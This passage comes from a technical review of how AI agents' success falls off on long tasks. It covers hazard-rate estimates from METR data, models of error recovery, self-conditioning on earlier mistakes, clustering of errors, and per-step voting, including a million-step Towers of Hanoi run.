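Zhao first proved that the Weibull shape fitted to the ordinary success curve is a minimum for the k within tasks. In Zhao's model, every task has its own difficulty, which multiplies a pattern of risk common to all tasks, and differences in difficulty can only flatten the average curve. A fit of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a within-task k of 0.6, 1 or 3. When Zhao simulated tasks that had constant hazard rates (k = 1) but differed in difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53.

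Pairs of runs supply the missing information. The chance that two independent runs of a task both succeed is the square of the chance that one does. Squaring that chance has the same effect as doubling the total risk during the task. Under a constant hazard rate, the total risk doubles when the task becomes twice as long. If the hazard rate rises during the task, with k = 2, the total risk doubles when the task becomes only 1.41 times as long. If the rate falls, with k = 0.5, the task has to become four times as long. The general factor is 2^(1/k). This factor is the same for easy and hard tasks, so averaging over them doesn't change it.

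An analyst can therefore calculate k from the horizontal distance between two curves, one for success in a single run and the other for success in both of two runs. For example, on a METR-style curve with a steepness β of 0.8, single runs succeed half the time at T50, and both of two runs succeed 33% of the time if k is 0.8, 36% if k is 1, and 43% if k is 2. More agreement between runs implies a higher k, because it means that differences between tasks have flattened the average curve more, so the curve for each task must be steeper.

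### Zhao's results

Zhao applied the method to METR's two public data releases. The older one has 170 tasks and the newer one has 228. They share 155 tasks, so the newer release is not an independent check on the older. No model's 95% confidence interval clearly indicated a falling hazard rate in any of the main analyses. Zhao called this a failure to detect a falling rate, which is weaker than evidence that the rate does not fall.

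The five leading models in the older release (o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) showed signs of a rising hazard rate, with estimated k ranging from about 2 to 4. If k is 3, doubling a task's length multiplies the cumulative hazard by eight. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a task would then succeed 43% of the time on one twice as long, compared with 81% under a constant hazard rate.

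The results from the newer release are less stable. In the main analysis, nine of ten leading models again had a k clearly above 1. When Zhao kept only the tasks whose lengths came from timed human attempts, none of the ten had a k clearly above 1. The same was true of all six models that could be analysed using only tasks with estimated times. The cause may be that the mix of tasks changes with length, or that the human times contain errors, but Zhao could not tell which.

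According to Zhao, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría used the same data to fit curves for how often agents succeed in all four of four runs. The task length at which they did so half the time was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than their ordinary T50. It would be four times shorter under a constant hazard rate, so this result also suggests that k is above 1, though it depends on similar assumptions.

One of those assumptions is that repeated runs are independent once the task is fixed. A server problem could make runs launched together fail together, which would increase the agreement between them and raise the estimate of k. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches. All five leading models in the older release still had a k clearly above 1, as did three of the five that could be analysed in the newer one. This check doesn't rule out the effect of problems that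 last across batches.

The method also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, that the decision to rerun a task does not depend on how earlier runs went, and that the average success curve has METR's logistic form. METR's data are not enough to verify these assumptions. Random errors in the human times would probably make k look too low, so they are unlikely to explain the high values in the older release.

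Even if all these assumptions hold, a k above 1 has two possible explanations. The hazard rate may rise while the agent works, perhaps because errors compound. This explanation again assumes that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a longer one. Alternatively, difficulty may grow faster than the time a human needs. A four-hour task may require a harder idea than a one-hour task, so the agent could face a higher risk from the first minute, even if that risk never rises during the work.

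The rival interpretation is hard to dismiss because the time humans take on a task is an uneven measure of its difficulty, as Nguyen and Fithian showed for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. The easiest tasks do not fully explain the result, since four of the five leading models in the older release still had a k clearly above 1 after Zhao excluded tasks under eight minutes.

Pranay Mahendrakar had already made a similar distinction informally in the preprint *Three hazards under one horizon* (October 2026). As Zhao reports it, Mahendrakar treats the constant-hazard, step-by-step and logistic accounts as descriptions of different levels of the same data. Which account is right barely affects the trend in T50, but it affects every forecast about high reliability. Mahendrakar recommended that evaluators publish the spread of success rates across tasks, measured from repeated attempts.

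### Cutting one task at several lengths

Researchers would have to observe the same task at several lengths to choose between the two readings, and METR has never done this. Zhao proposed cutting a task into nested versions and running each many times. An eight-hour task, for example, could have versions that end after one, two and four hours. Under a constant hazard rate, each doubling of the length would square the success rate. A steeper drop would mean the risk rises during the task. Differences in difficulty between tasks could not explain the drop, because all the versions come from one task.

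Zhao also suggested inserting errors on purpose. Researchers could plant the same mistake in some runs, leave others clean, and compare the results. The agent has recovered if it finds and fixes the mistake. It shows self-conditioning if the mistake stays in its context and it then makes more unrelated errors than in the clean runs. The closest experiments so far use simple artificial tasks, in which researchers can set the number of steps and score each one.

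## Recovery, repeated errors and voting between steps

The AI researcher Yann LeCun applied the arithmetic of the product law to language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of being an error that the model can never undo, an answer of n tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)^n. The argument implies that long answers will almost always go wrong.

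In a short note on a Stanford website, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the argument's algebra but questions its premises, which the per-step argument about agents shares. In particular, a mistake need not be final if a program such as a proof checker tests the model's output, because the model can discard a rejected step and try again.

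### Adding recovery to the model

Miranda's alternative model has two states, on track and off track. At each step a run that is on track leaves it with probability e, and a run that is off track returns with probability r. Solving the model gives the chance of being on track after n steps:

P(on track) = r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)^n

When r = 0, this is LeCun's formula. When r is positive, the second term shrinks toward zero and the probability levels off at r/(e + r). If e is 1% and r is 5%, it levels off at 83%, and a run of 3,000 steps is as likely to end on track as a run of 300. Miranda proposed the model as a hypothesis to test and reported no data.

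The levelling off is too optimistic for many agent tasks, because an agent cannot take back a sent message or restore a deleted file that had no backup. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a third state, permanent failure, which an off-track run enters with probability b per step. If the probability of repair is r per step, the agent eventually repairs a fraction r/(r + b) of its errors. In the paper's example, 3% of steps introduce an error and b is 5%. Raising r from 0 to 25% raises the chance that a run has not permanently failed after 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%.

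In this model, the chance of success still falls exponentially in the long run, but more slowly. Ord read the exponential fit to METR's data as a sign that agents recover poorly, but an agent that repairs most of its errors at a steady rate would also produce an exponential curve.

Recovering from errors can make an agent much more likely to complete a long task. In a task of 300 steps, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time makes three errors on average. If every error is fatal, it completes the task 5% of the time. If it catches and repairs 90% of its errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and it succeeds 74% of the time. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% per step, without repairs, would have the same effect.

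### How often agents repair their errors

Agents repair many errors. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) includes a manual analysis of successful runs on 36 tasks. In 39% to 44% of them, depending on the agent's training, an error occurred and the agent diagnosed and fixed it.

Runs that end in failure can often still be saved after a damaging step. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 60 coding runs of 38 to 100 steps and estimated the chance of success at different points by continuing the runs from there. After the step that reduced this chance the most, a median of 19 more steps passed before the run could no longer be saved. Nine runs reached that point within the first five steps, and another nine only at the last step.

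Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends heavily on the task. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs. The agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering but only 19% in computer use, where agents worked in a terminal. Coding agents overlooked their mistakes more often, but tests exposed the errors and confirmed the repairs. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the first mistake in only about one run in seven.

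These rates are well below the 90% in the example, but they are not directly comparable because they cover whole runs, which often contain several errors. The repair rate for a single error is probably higher.

To study how repairs go wrong, Wang and colleagues had an AI model, Claude, analyse 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of agents answering questions. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent that noticed it was stuck in a loop typically changed its next action but kept the false belief behind the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

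Returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so a restart would have repeated it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't be used to estimate how often repairs succeed.

### Self-conditioning

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, started from the same assumptions as LeCun, whose 2023 slides included the heading "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", but drew a more hopeful conclusion. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps an agent can complete with success rate s is

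H = ln s / ln p

Under the product law, a chain with a 50% success rate can have 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the achievable chain about ten times longer, though a test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point.

The researchers then tested whether accuracy stays constant by giving the model a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In the basic version, the model gets one word per turn, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model can fail only in execution, because the words it is given serve as the plan and the dictionary contains all the knowledge it needs.

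All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn when they answered without writing out any reasoning. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. The researchers checked only whether the model had added correctly to its own previous total, so carrying a wrong total forward does not by itself explain the fall.

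Either the growing length of the conversation or the errors in it could have caused the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose.

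The authors call this self-conditioning and found that larger models were no less prone to it. They suggest it happens because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before answering, behaved differently. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when all were right. The authors suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get answers right rather than to continue a text. The models also worked through each turn afresh, without seeing their earlier reasoning. Removing old turns from the context also helped models without reasoning, but this works only because the task requires nothing from earlier turns except the latest total.

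Reasoning also let models do far more steps within a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers. Among models using reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps at 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If the error rate was constant, these results imply an accuracy per step of 99.81% for Gemini and 99.99% for GPT-5, so an improvement of less than 0.2 percentage points let GPT-5 complete 18 times as many steps.

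Reasoning may not remove self-conditioning in all cases. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that reasoning models, like ordinary ones, were less likely to get an item right after getting more of the earlier items wrong. However, a hard problem produces errors both early and late, so this pattern could appear even if early errors had no effect on later ones. Sinha and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by planting the errors themselves, but they tested reasoning on only one family of models and one artificial task.

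### Accuracy cliffs and clusters of errors

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, had five leading models, including GPT-5, repeat one operation many times without tools. In one task the model replaced each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, and in another it added long numbers. A constant, independent error rate failed to fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then collapsed, at lengths ranging from 7 to 344. The authors describe the collapse with the formula

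P(all N steps correct) = exp(−β × N × α^(N−1))

where β is the initial error rate and α measures how quickly errors build up. If α is 1, the curve is an ordinary exponential. Their estimates of α ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. Even a value of 1.01 has a large effect over a long task. A model with an initial error rate of 0.1% would complete 76% of 100-step tasks, 23% of 200-step tasks and 0.3% of 300-step tasks. With α at 1, it would complete 74% of the 300-step tasks.

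The experiment supports a collapse of this kind but not this particular formula, because other curves with a similar collapse fit the data about as well. Independent errors that become more frequent in longer tasks would also give the same curve, so it does not establish Hou and colleagues' conclusion that errors at different steps influence one another.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that small inaccuracies build up in the attention mechanism, which determines how much weight a model gives to each earlier token, until they are large enough to produce a wrong token. This explanation does not depend on the model having its own earlier mistakes in its input. Their two-parameter formula closely matched the accuracy of three models on a variety of repetitive tasks, with some deviations.

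On realistic tasks, errors cluster. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this gap is probably due to differences between tasks, since an agent makes many errors close together on a hard task even if none of them causes the next.

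When errors cluster, calculating from the average error rate underestimates the chance of an error-free run. In the software figures, a step that follows a correct one is 97% accurate. Every step in an error-free run follows a correct one, so the chance of completing 30 steps without an error is 40%. The figures imply a long-run error rate of about 4.8%, and multiplying the average accuracy of 95.2% over 30 steps gives only 23%. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more runs error-free, but the other runs have more errors to repair.

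In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) propose a way to test any agent's logs for such dependence. They sort the steps into states such as planning or calling a tool, estimate how often each state leads to another, and check whether the steps before the current one help predict the next state. The fitted model predicted success rates in new runs of seven simulated agent systems to within about 5 percentage points. They left real coding runs for later work, so their results do not yet show whether real agents' errors are independent, clustered or increasingly frequent.

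### Voting on each step

A system can also try each step several times and take a majority vote, rather than repairing errors afterwards. With three independent attempts, each 99% accurate, and assuming wrong attempts agree with each other, the vote is wrong when at least two attempts fail. This has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, which raises the success rate of the 300-step task from about 5% to about 91%. If the three attempts always make the same mistake, voting doesn't help and the success rate stays at about 5%.

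A more efficient method is to keep sampling until one answer leads every other by k votes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this rule. If a correct answer with probability p competes against a single wrong answer, it wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

At 99% accuracy and a lead of three, the wrong answer wins about once in a million steps. The method averages only 3.06 attempts per step, barely more than a fixed vote of three, because it makes extra attempts only when the answers disagree. The table applies both methods to the 300-step task and varies the share of errors common to all attempts at a step.

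| Share of errors common to all attempts | Majority of three | First answer to lead by three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 99.97% |
| 10% | 69% | 74% |
| 50% | 22% | 22% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

If just a tenth of errors are common to all attempts, no number of votes can raise success above 74%.

Sinha and colleagues got only marginal gains from majority voting on their addition task. One possible reason is that every attempt started from the same conversation, including its earlier mistakes, although they did not test this explanation.

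### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues gave each step to a separate agent with a fresh context. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. A system that made an error once in a thousand moves, with no error correction, would make about a thousand mistakes.

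Each agent made a single move. It received the general strategy, the current disk positions and the previous move, and returned its move and the resulting position for the next agent. The system accepted the first answer to lead by three votes. It discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were often signs of confused reasoning. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and completed all the moves without an error.

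The run needed at least three replies per move, or more than three million in all. The authors estimated that their choice of model saved thousands of dollars over the other proprietary models they considered. In their analysis, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the cost rises only slightly faster than the length of the task.

Splitting the task into single moves is essential to keeping the cost down. At 99% accuracy per move, their formula implies that voting on blocks of 1,000 moves would cost more than 10,000 times as much as voting on each move, because two attempts at a block would almost never match.

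The errors were close enough to independent for voting to work. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. This rules out a strong tendency for errors to recur on the same moves, but not a weak one. In the full run, some moves were much more error-prone than others, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious replies reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

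Error rates per move also did not rise noticeably as the researchers added disks. This fits the idea that a model's accumulating context, rather than task length, causes accuracy to decline in other experiments.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied a working strategy, and a short description contains everything the next agent needs. Each position has one correct next move, so the system can count votes by exact match. The researchers could also measure the error rate in advance, because they knew the right answer to every step.

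In open-ended work, the number of steps and the boundaries between them may be unknown, and two good solutions may look quite different. Meyerson and colleagues began to address this with agents that also vote on how to divide a problem. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but leave open whether some important problems cannot be broken into small enough steps.

Voting also fails on any step where the model is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose one of the 300 steps is a judgement that the model gets right only 40% of the time. Even if the attempts are independent, taking the majority of three votes completes the whole task 32% of the time. Requiring an answer to lead by three votes lowers this to 23%, because more votes make the common wrong answer more likely to win. Such steps may well occur in planning, and an agent that carries out a bad plan perfectly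 will still fail. Rahman and colleagues found that reasoning or planning errors were the first mistake in 46% of the runs that went wrong.
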